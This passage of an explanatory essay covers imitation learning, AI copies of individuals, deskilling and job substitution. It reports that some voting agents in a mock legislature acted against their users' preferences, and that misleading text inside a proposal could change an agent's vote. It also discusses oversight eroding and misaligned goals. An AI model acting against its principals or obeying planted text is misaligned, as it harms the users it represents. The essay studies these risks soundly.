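*Against mimicry* considers a simpler response, which is to maximise a score instead of aiming for exact resemblance. The robot could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or a rater could judge how well each action reproduced the intended behaviour. Either method would favour slow stacking. But the robot would then be pursuing a goal or a rater's approval, so the copycat's guarantee would no longer apply.

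### Small mistakes in long tasks

A copy with all the person's abilities can still go wrong in a long task, because each action affects which situation comes next. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver is trained almost entirely on views from the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the verge, its view is one that rarely appeared in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

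Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of these compounding errors. Suppose a copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the person meets, and each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the person + T²ε

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the extra cost could reach 100, as bad as going wrong at every step. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this limit, and Ross and colleagues point to problems where the cost actually grows this way.

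Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, but never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. On average, it gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a ten-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. A copy with the same error rate that always recovers immediately gets an average of one step wrong in 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a copy on the person's demonstrations. They let the copy do the task, record the situations it gets into, and ask the person what they would have done in each. They add these answers to the data, train a new copy on everything, and repeat. The person thus gives advice about the verge of the road without having to drive there. After enough rounds, under certain assumptions,

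cost of the copy ≤ cost of the person + uTε + a constant

Now ε is the error rate in the situations the copy itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the person could always recover at an extra cost of 2, the term uTε would be 2 for a task with 100 steps and a 1% error rate. If a mistake cannot be undone, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

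Researchers tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A program trained only on an expert's laps didn't improve when given more laps, because they were all similar and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. A program trained with DAgger stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the program that learned only from demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the program had never seen how to get free. Programs trained with DAgger got stuck during training and learned to get free.

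DAgger is still in common use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that use websites, with a teacher that corrects the agent's failed attempts in writing. The teacher can make mistakes, such as blaming the wrong step or referring to something that was never on the page, and the paper's analysis has to allow for them. A person who corrects an assistant could make the same mistakes, but DAgger's original guarantee assumes that the teacher doesn't make them.

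### When length matters less, and when it matters more

The quadratic bound is too high for many copies. Foster and colleagues studied behavioural cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. Summed over a recording, this loss measures how probable the whole recording is under the copy, so training favours copies that match entire runs as well as single steps. They prove that the number of recordings needed doesn't have to grow with the task's length if the copy can represent the person's policy exactly, it applies the same rule at every step, and the total reward has a fixed maximum. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, copies did no worse at longer tasks.

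They also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this in general. Corrections still help in practice, and one likely reason is that real learners often can't represent the people they copy, with the block robot being an extreme case.

Rohatgi and colleagues found that the number of steps matters again for learners with this limitation. Standard training can choose a copy that is much further from the person than the best one available, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Another method avoids this growth in principle but requires too much computation to be practical. They also prove that no training loss that adds up errors step by step can avoid the growth, even if the learner asks the person for corrections.

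Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are often continuous. A language model can choose the same word as a person, but a robot arm will hardly ever turn by exactly the same angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task. If an error of one millimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would be almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

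The result holds even in systems that settle on their own after a disturbance. In one simulation, a controller that did nothing strayed further from the right path at first than the trained copies did, but ended up closer to it than any of them because its errors didn't build up. The copies' imitation of the expert had destabilised a system that was stable on its own.

The proof applies to copies that respond smoothly and predictably to each new situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that other designs did better, including ones that commit to several actions before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and a second one, collecting more varied demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable, no method that uses only ordinary demonstrations can rule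 out exponential growth in the copy's errors.

### How well models copy particular people

In most of these studies the expert is a program or a skilled player, and the copy can practise one well-defined task. Copying a particular person's opinions and choices is a different problem. Researchers usually give a language model information about someone and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

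The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic information scored about 70%. These scores are relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation got 68% right.

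*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers to held-back questions with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins.

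To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers to a question than other people had twins who gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
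|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twin was 75% accurate, only slightly better than the 73% accuracy of a model given no information about the person. The person's extra answers did not make the twin significantly more accurate than demographic facts did, but they did improve the correlation.

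Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested an even simpler method, which answers each question with the average of everyone else's answers. It beat the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average requires other people's answers to the question, so it can't replace a twin on new questions. But its accuracy shows that a high score doesn't require any knowledge of the individual.

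To test whether people are too inconsistent to predict, Ahn and colleagues looked at participants who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation between people was stable. Most of that was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

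The records contained more information than the language model used. In one dataset, a simple statistical model that learned from other participants' answers accounted for 15% of the differences between people, compared with 5% for the language model. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than an older one. Two models recovered less about individuals after being fine-tuned on people's answers, even though one model's answers varied from person to person about as much as real answers do.

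Some results are more encouraging. The language model did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on most others. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins from German survey data and reported an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. It also found that a person's past answers worked better in their original form than as a written summary. Still, Ahn and colleagues' results show why figures like these need to be compared with those from a prediction that is the same for everyone.

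None of these studies tested a personal model like Branwen's, which would learn continually from a person's own writing and ask them questions, but they do suggest what an inadequate one would get wrong. In 2019 Cohen argued that an imperfect imitator would mostly miss people's quirks, and that getting someone's values slightly wrong is very different from producing an imitator that is indifferent to human life. Digital twins seem to fit this pattern, since they do best on what people have in common. This is reassuring if the fear is extinction, which almost nobody wants, but much less so for someone who wants an assistant to act on their behalf, because the model is most likely to miss the ways they differ from everyone else.

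### Training assistants makes them worse copies

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to those responses. Models trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images predicted the responses less well than the original models in almost every comparison.

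Instruction training makes models slightly worse at predicting people, and the loss has grown. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the original models became better at predicting people. The losses were largest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that a model learns people's rules of thumb and characteristic mistakes from human text, then loses them when developers train it to give correct answers.

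A model that stops making someone's reasoning mistakes copies them less accurately but may well help them more. So the finding matters most for proposals that need an accurate prediction of the person, including ones that ask an ordinary chatbot what its user would do. It also gives some support to Branwen's plan to start from a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant.

Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, education or questionnaire results barely changed its predictions. Further training doesn't always make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than the original model did, even in new tasks.

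### Agents that vote for their users

A voting agent that copies its user can be useful because the user may not have time to read every proposal. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the political scientist Andrew Hall and his colleagues Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe a 2026 class in which 30 Stanford students trained such agents. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals. A week later, each student's agent, which had no access to those votes, interviewed the student and then voted on the same proposals.

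The agents matched their users' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had an independent 62% chance of matching each vote, at least two perfect scores would occur in about 3% of such classes, so some agents were probably better copies than others. The two students whose agents scored perfectly had used the interviews unusually well. One asked the agent for its hardest questions, and the other had the agent challenge his answers.

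Neither strategy has been retested, and the class compared the agents only with chance. An agent that voted with the majority of students might have done as well, as in the studies of digital twins. Some students may also have changed their minds during the week, which would have made even a perfect account of their current views look inaccurate.

The agents then took part in a mock legislature, where they could trade tokens for votes and the students couldn't intervene. One agent voted against all of its user's preferences. Another changed sides on the proposal its user cared about most. Many paid other agents to vote the way those agents were already voting. Hall and his colleagues concluded that an agent needs to know how strongly its user holds each view and what they would give up for it. A list of yes and no votes doesn't contain that information, so even an agent with a perfect score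 on the ten proposals might negotiate poorly.

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an agent agreed with Hall about a politically charged proposal that he chose because it was hard. He also wrote instructions that made a model agree with ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, on over 90% of 35 proposals. ISS is probably easier to copy than a student because it applies general principles that he could put into the instructions. The agreement varied noticeably with small changes in wording, and Hall found that misleading text in a proposal could also change an agent's vote.

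### Whether a copy can surpass its original

Imperfect copying is sometimes an advantage. Suppose a bookkeeper puts 80% of receipts in the right category and makes random slips with the rest. An exact copy is also right 80% of the time, and gets ten receipts in a row right only 11% of the time. But if the copy always chooses the category it predicts the bookkeeper is most likely to choose, it gets every receipt right. Developers can do this by changing how the model picks its answer, without training a different one.

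The same method makes consistent mistakes worse. If the bookkeeper has misunderstood a rule and files 60% of train tickets under entertainment, the copy will file all of them there.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how a learner can match an expert's behavior without the expert's occasional slips. Recordings alone work poorly for long tasks. If the expert slips at 10% of steps, only about one recording in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a slip. As tasks get longer, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as fast as slip-free recordings become rarer. If the learner can ask the expert about situations it reaches itself, even with advice that can contain slips, the number of rounds needed grows far more slowly, at most roughly with the square of the task's length.

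When the learner doesn't know how the expert errs, their guarantee assumes that the clean expert always acts the same way in a given situation. It also requires

η(1 + ρ) < 1

where η is how often the expert slips and ρ is the highest probability that a slip leads to any one action. If every slip leads to the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the expert must slip less than half the time. If slips are scattered evenly over ten actions, the limit rises to 91%. This is the bookkeeper's case in general form, because the right action has to stand out from each of the wrong ones.

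Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on sums and school mathematics problems, using error-prone programs as the experts. It did much better than ordinary cloning when the experts made many mistakes, and about as well when they made few. However, a copy that removes a person's slips is only as good as that person is without them, and it doesn't discover rules the person never knew.

People also improve by learning, and a copy would have to reproduce that. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post from March 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't reproduce it. Someone who works on a problem for a year ends up with ideas they couldn't have had at the start. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate how people work things out over seconds, using the text it has been given, but not how their understanding changes over weeks or months.

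Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Suppose an imitator watched AlphaZero progress from beginner to strong player. Byrnes doubts that the imitator could then become far stronger by predicting what AlphaZero would do next. For the same reason, he doubts that a model trained on a century of scientific work could make the next century's discoveries.

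A supporter of imitation replied that future imitators could manage both, provided the chess imitator could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Better methods might imitate people faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. Developers might also achieve most of this by regularly fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes answered that the learning would then come from the code that chooses the data and updates the model, not from imitation.

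This disagreement is partly about what counts as imitation, but the safety case depends on the answer. If each update makes the model better at predicting what the person would have learned, the model is still a copy, though developers would need good evidence of how people learn over months. If the updates instead reward whatever works, the copycat's guarantee no longer applies. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past the ceiling without such a reward, by giving the person more help in each round. The abilities of today's leading models don't settle the dispute, because their developers train them with rewards as well as imitation.

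## When the copy takes the person's place

A person who has been copied still has the work of correcting the copy's mistakes, but once the copy needs no correction, they may have nothing left to do, however faithfully it reproduces their judgement.

A translator whose agency trains a perfect copy of her may lose her income and the power to bargain for more. If she stops translating, her skill will fade. If the agency sends out the copy's work without asking her, she no longer decides how a sentence should read. These losses can occur separately. For example, a translator who owns her copy and lives off its earnings keeps her income but may still lose her skill.

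### Substitutes and complements

In 2018 the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan contrasted "human-imitative AI", which aims to reproduce human intelligence, with "intelligence augmentation", which uses computers to extend what people can do. A search engine augments its users by finding facts they could never have memorised. Jordan later co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which argues that measuring AI by how well it replicates people tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. His *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) calls for engineers to design whole systems with social welfare as a central aim.

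In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that imitation could shift power from workers to the owners of machines. A machine complements a worker if it makes the worker's time more valuable, as a bulldozer does for its driver, and substitutes for the worker if it can do the job alone. Workers a business needs can insist on a share of what it earns, but those it can replace depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines, even if the economy as a whole grows richer. The trap is that they may also lose the political influence they would need to change this.

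When an experienced engineer resigns, her employer can't keep what she knows. But once her knowledge is copied into data or a trained model, a company can own it, sell it and run a thousand copies of it.

Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth. He imagines machines that took over every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument against copying only the work people already do, but it is weaker against copying inventors, since an accurate copy of an inventor might produce new goods too.

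He gives several reasons why developers and companies favour imitation anyway. Researchers know that a task is possible if a person can do it. Managers find it easy to swap a machine into an existing job and measure the saving. Taxes also encourage imitation, since the top US federal rate in 2021 was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

A tool can also replace one person and help another, so calling it a substitute or a help requires saying for whom. A program that copies interpreters may put them out of work while letting a small shopkeeper sell abroad. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb raised this objection, and Brynjolfsson accepted that the boundary was blurry but still thought the overall direction mattered.

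### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Branwen's argument in *Guardian Angels* is about speed. He starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps can go faster. If a person's review takes a fraction r of the original time, and a machine does everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is spent on review. However fast the machine is, the job will still take at least an hour, so it can't be sped up more than tenfold.

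| Speed-up of the other nine hours | Overall speed-up with review | Overall speed-up without review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 111 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,111 times |

Dropping the review raises output by only 22% if the machine doubles the speed of the work, but multiplies it by twelve if the machine works 100 times faster. A programmer who has to check ten AI agents can't compete with 10,000 agents that nobody checks. Branwen concludes that AI tools complement workers only as long as companies can't remove the workers, and that the incentive to remove them keeps growing.

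The calculation leaves out the losses that review prevents. Suppose each job needs an hour of review, which costs a company $100, the reviewer catches every mistake, and a mistake would cost $10,000. If the machine makes a mistake in one job out of 50, review prevents an average loss of $200 per job and is worth keeping. At one in 500, it prevents an average loss of only $20, less than the review costs. The pressure to remove people therefore depends on how reliable the machine is as well as how fast.

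Whether the company keeps the review also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If customers bear $9,000 of each $10,000 loss, the review saves the company only $20 per job even at the higher error rate, and the company will be tempted to drop it. Making the company liable for the full loss would change that decision without any change to the machine.

Branwen's own plan for a model of each person faces the same limit. A hundredfold gain on a ten-hour job leaves the principal at most six minutes, even if the model takes no time. That is rarely enough to check ten hours of work, though it may be enough to choose a goal. Branwen wants principals to spend their time choosing what is worth doing, like the board of a company, and to leave the methods to the model.

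### Income and bargaining power

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, searched US payroll records for signs that AI was replacing workers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other occupations it grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go.

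The researchers then used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate two kinds of AI use. In automating use, people hand a task to the model, while in complementary use they work through it with the model, check their own work or learn something. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use in their occupation. Among workers aged 41 to 49, it was about two points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use.

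One possible reason is that AI can more easily replace knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned by practice, and few of those appear in a model's training text. If that is right, imitation affects young workers first because their knowledge is the easiest to copy.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference falls to nine points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a result of compatible size in a national household survey, though with different definitions and timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated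 before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in exposed occupations started to rise before ChatGPT came out, and that the pattern looks similar whether the researchers measure exposure by automating or by augmenting use.

Jobs where people often use AI to augment their work may also have been better jobs to begin with. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that they pay more than jobs where people often use AI to automate work, but the salaries date from 2022, before AI could have had much effect on them. So there is fairly good evidence that young people are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence that this happens because people use AI as a substitute.

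Payroll data don't show whose knowledge the machines learned from. Trainers and crowd workers who write or compare example answers for AI companies clearly supply some of it, and the model keeps what it learned after the workers' contracts end. Ordinary work can also leave a usable record. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a language model turned logs of individual developers' sessions with coding agents into written instructions for an agent to follow. An employer could keep those instructions after the developer left. But agents completed tasks best with generic instructions, not ones based on a particular developer's habits. The study tested agents' performance and is not an example of workers training their replacements.

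### What people can do once the help is gone

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that separates help that teaches from help that weakens:

skilling effect = (average result of people who had help and then lost it) − (average result of people who never had it)

The skilling effect is positive when help leaves people better at working on their own, as a good teacher's does, and negative when it leaves them worse at it than if they had never had the help.

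*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured this with fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI assistant that already had the solutions, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. The second experiment used a test beforehand to avoid this problem. Among its 585 participants, the figures were 71% and 77%, a skilling effect of −6 points.

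The result varied with how people said they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of those who had it | Problems solved after it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Never had it | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one, although the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. Participants also had no financial stake in their answers. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, so the experiments show an immediate effect but don't show whether it lasts.

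Studies of programming show a similar pattern. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tools in a study where 54 computer science students built a small web game. One was an agent that edited the students' code directly, and the other was a chatbot, running on the same model, that offered only short generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored over 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial with 52 mostly junior engineers who were using an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz straight afterwards and were not significantly faster.

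The design of the help seems to matter. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version built to act as a tutor reduced this harm.

These studies all involve people doing something new or unpractised. It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out growths on a doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at centres that had introduced such a system. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients differed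 between the two periods, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The trial's margin of error rules out a fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different things. The experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did find more with the AI, but their results afterwards were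 not significantly different from their results before it.

There is therefore good evidence that learners who take answers from a machine lose skill, at least over the short term, but it is still unclear whether experts do.

### The power to decide

A person can keep the formal right to approve everything a machine does and still have little say in it. Reviewers who get six minutes to check ten hours of work will mostly approve it.

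Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time. To oversee an AI agent, someone has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert for rare mistakes. People keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does for them. The argument dates to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that users of AI agents face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them, and that experienced developers come to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

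This position paper reviews other people's studies to support a recommendation and reports no new experiment. Some of those studies concern judgement more than skill. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well. The users rated those conversations favourably, so a satisfaction score would have counted them as help.

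In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged whether news items were true, in sessions two weeks apart. Talking to an AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. On new items they judged alone later in each session, their accuracy fell by nearly eight points from one session to the next. They partly recovered between sessions, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, but the help did not make them better at judging news on their own.

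Some junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI, and the researchers thought that recruiters were losing the habit of deciding which tasks to hand over to it. But other recruiters used ChatGPT to learn about the technical jobs they were hiring for.

Results can improve even when the overseer becomes less skilled. Suppose a machine errs in 2% of jobs and a sharp reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes, so that 0.2% of jobs end with an uncaught mistake. If a better machine errs in only 0.2% of jobs and its bored reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the figure falls to 0.1%. For routine work, this is the strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues. It fails when the machine meets a situation in which it is suddenly wrong most of the time, because the reviewer has lost the skill to notice. The reply also covers only mistakes.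 A machine whose goals differ from the reviewer's could make few errors by its own standard and still not do what the reviewer wants.

### Reasons to hand a task over

Most people who own a washing machine have lost the skill of washing sheets by hand and don't miss it. An adult who asks a chatbot for the answer to a fraction problem may likewise want only the answer, and a shop owner who asks an agent for a website may never need to understand the code. Liu's and Balepur's results describe a loss for these people only if they wanted the skill or will someday need it.

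People also sometimes give up decisions on purpose. Branwen says that his great-aunt's voicemail was always full when he tried to phone her. She had arranged this because she no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams. To keep control of her money, she had all her calls go through her daughter.

Delegation can also free time for things a person cares about more. A nurse who no longer fills in forms might spend an extra hour a day with patients or go home earlier, but the hospital might also employ fewer nurses. The same software could lead to any of these outcomes, and which one happens depends more on the nurse's contract than on how the software was trained.

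Copying does not displace people more than other kinds of training do. An assistant that has correctly inferred what house a player wants can build all of it without losing any of the reward it shares with the player, and an assistant rewarded only for its own work may even block the player. A helper may displace people sooner than a copy would, because it isn't limited to what those people can do.

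### Training objective or terms of ownership

In the translator's case, much depends on who owns the copy. Suppose she earns $300 a day by translating ten pages at $30 each. Her copy can translate 100 pages a day to the same standard.

If the agency owns the copy, it no longer needs the translator, and she earns nothing unless she negotiated a fee for the training data. If she owns the copy and can find enough clients at the old price, she earns $3,000 a day. But if every translator owns such a copy, ten times as many pages will be on offer and the price will probably fall. At $3 a page she earns the same as before she had the copy, and at $2 she earns less, $200 a day.

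Ownership therefore determines who gets the first gains, and how long they last depends on demand. In Brynjolfsson's hopeful example, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots grew too. Demand for translation might grow in the same way, but translators would get the extra work only if clients still needed them for it.

In a company, an assistant's principal is usually the employer, and the employee it replaces is a third party. The assistant can serve the employer's goals perfectly, by imitation or by inference, and still replace her. Training it to serve the employer better wouldn't protect her, but a contract, a union or a law might.

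The way people use a system matters too. Some people in the payroll study handed whole tasks to the Claude models, while others worked through tasks with them. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study got either answers or hints from the same assistant. A coding assistant that stops at decision points leaves more choices to the programmer, but an employer who wanted to replace the programmer could instruct it not to stop.

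The training objective still has some influence. To train a copy, someone has to record a person's work, which turns private knowledge into property, and the finished copy is designed to be able to act without that person. Training an assistant to give hints, or to ask before it decides, makes it easier for people to keep doing the work and making decisions themselves. The objective probably matters most for skill and judgement, where defaults shape what people do every day. It matters least for income, which depends on prices and contracts that no training objective controls.

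### Telling help from substitution

Tests can show which of these things is happening to a particular person. None of them requires knowing how the system was trained.

To test whether the system improves results by the person's own standards, the person first writes down what a good result would be. They then do some tasks with the system and some without it, in random order, and later judge the results without knowing which ones used the system. The system should also do some tasks alone. If it does as well alone as with the person, then the person's part adds nothing to the result, and an employer will eventually notice.

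The skilling effect is how using the system changes a person's ability to do the task without it. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to measure this. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the help throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at different times. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. The test should cover only skills that the person wants to keep or would need if the system failed, so that it doesn't count as harm the loss of skills people are happy to give up, such as washing clothes by hand.

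Testers can check whether a person has the power to overrule the system by planting mistakes and seeing whether the person finds them. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Someone who rejects 12, including eight of the wrong ones, is using their judgement. Someone who rejects none has no real control, even if the system gives them a button to reject recommendations. Testers should also check that the system stops when told to, and how much work it takes to reject a recommendation. A doctor who has to spend 20 minutes filling in forms to reject one will seldom do so.

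The great-aunt's arrangement gets good results, and she can still overrule her daughter, provided her daughter would hand the phone back if asked. It leaves her poorly able to manage without help, but she knew that when she chose it. The students who built a game with an agent got a better game but understood it less. Unlike her, they didn't knowingly accept this, since nobody had told them that they would later have to explain or extend the game, and that difference in consent matters more than the difference in skill.

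All three tests examine only people who use the system, so they leave out others it affects, such as a translator whose agency no longer calls her or a graduate whom a company never hired. To find out what happened to them, someone has to follow their earnings and employment, whether or not the system's users are satisfied.
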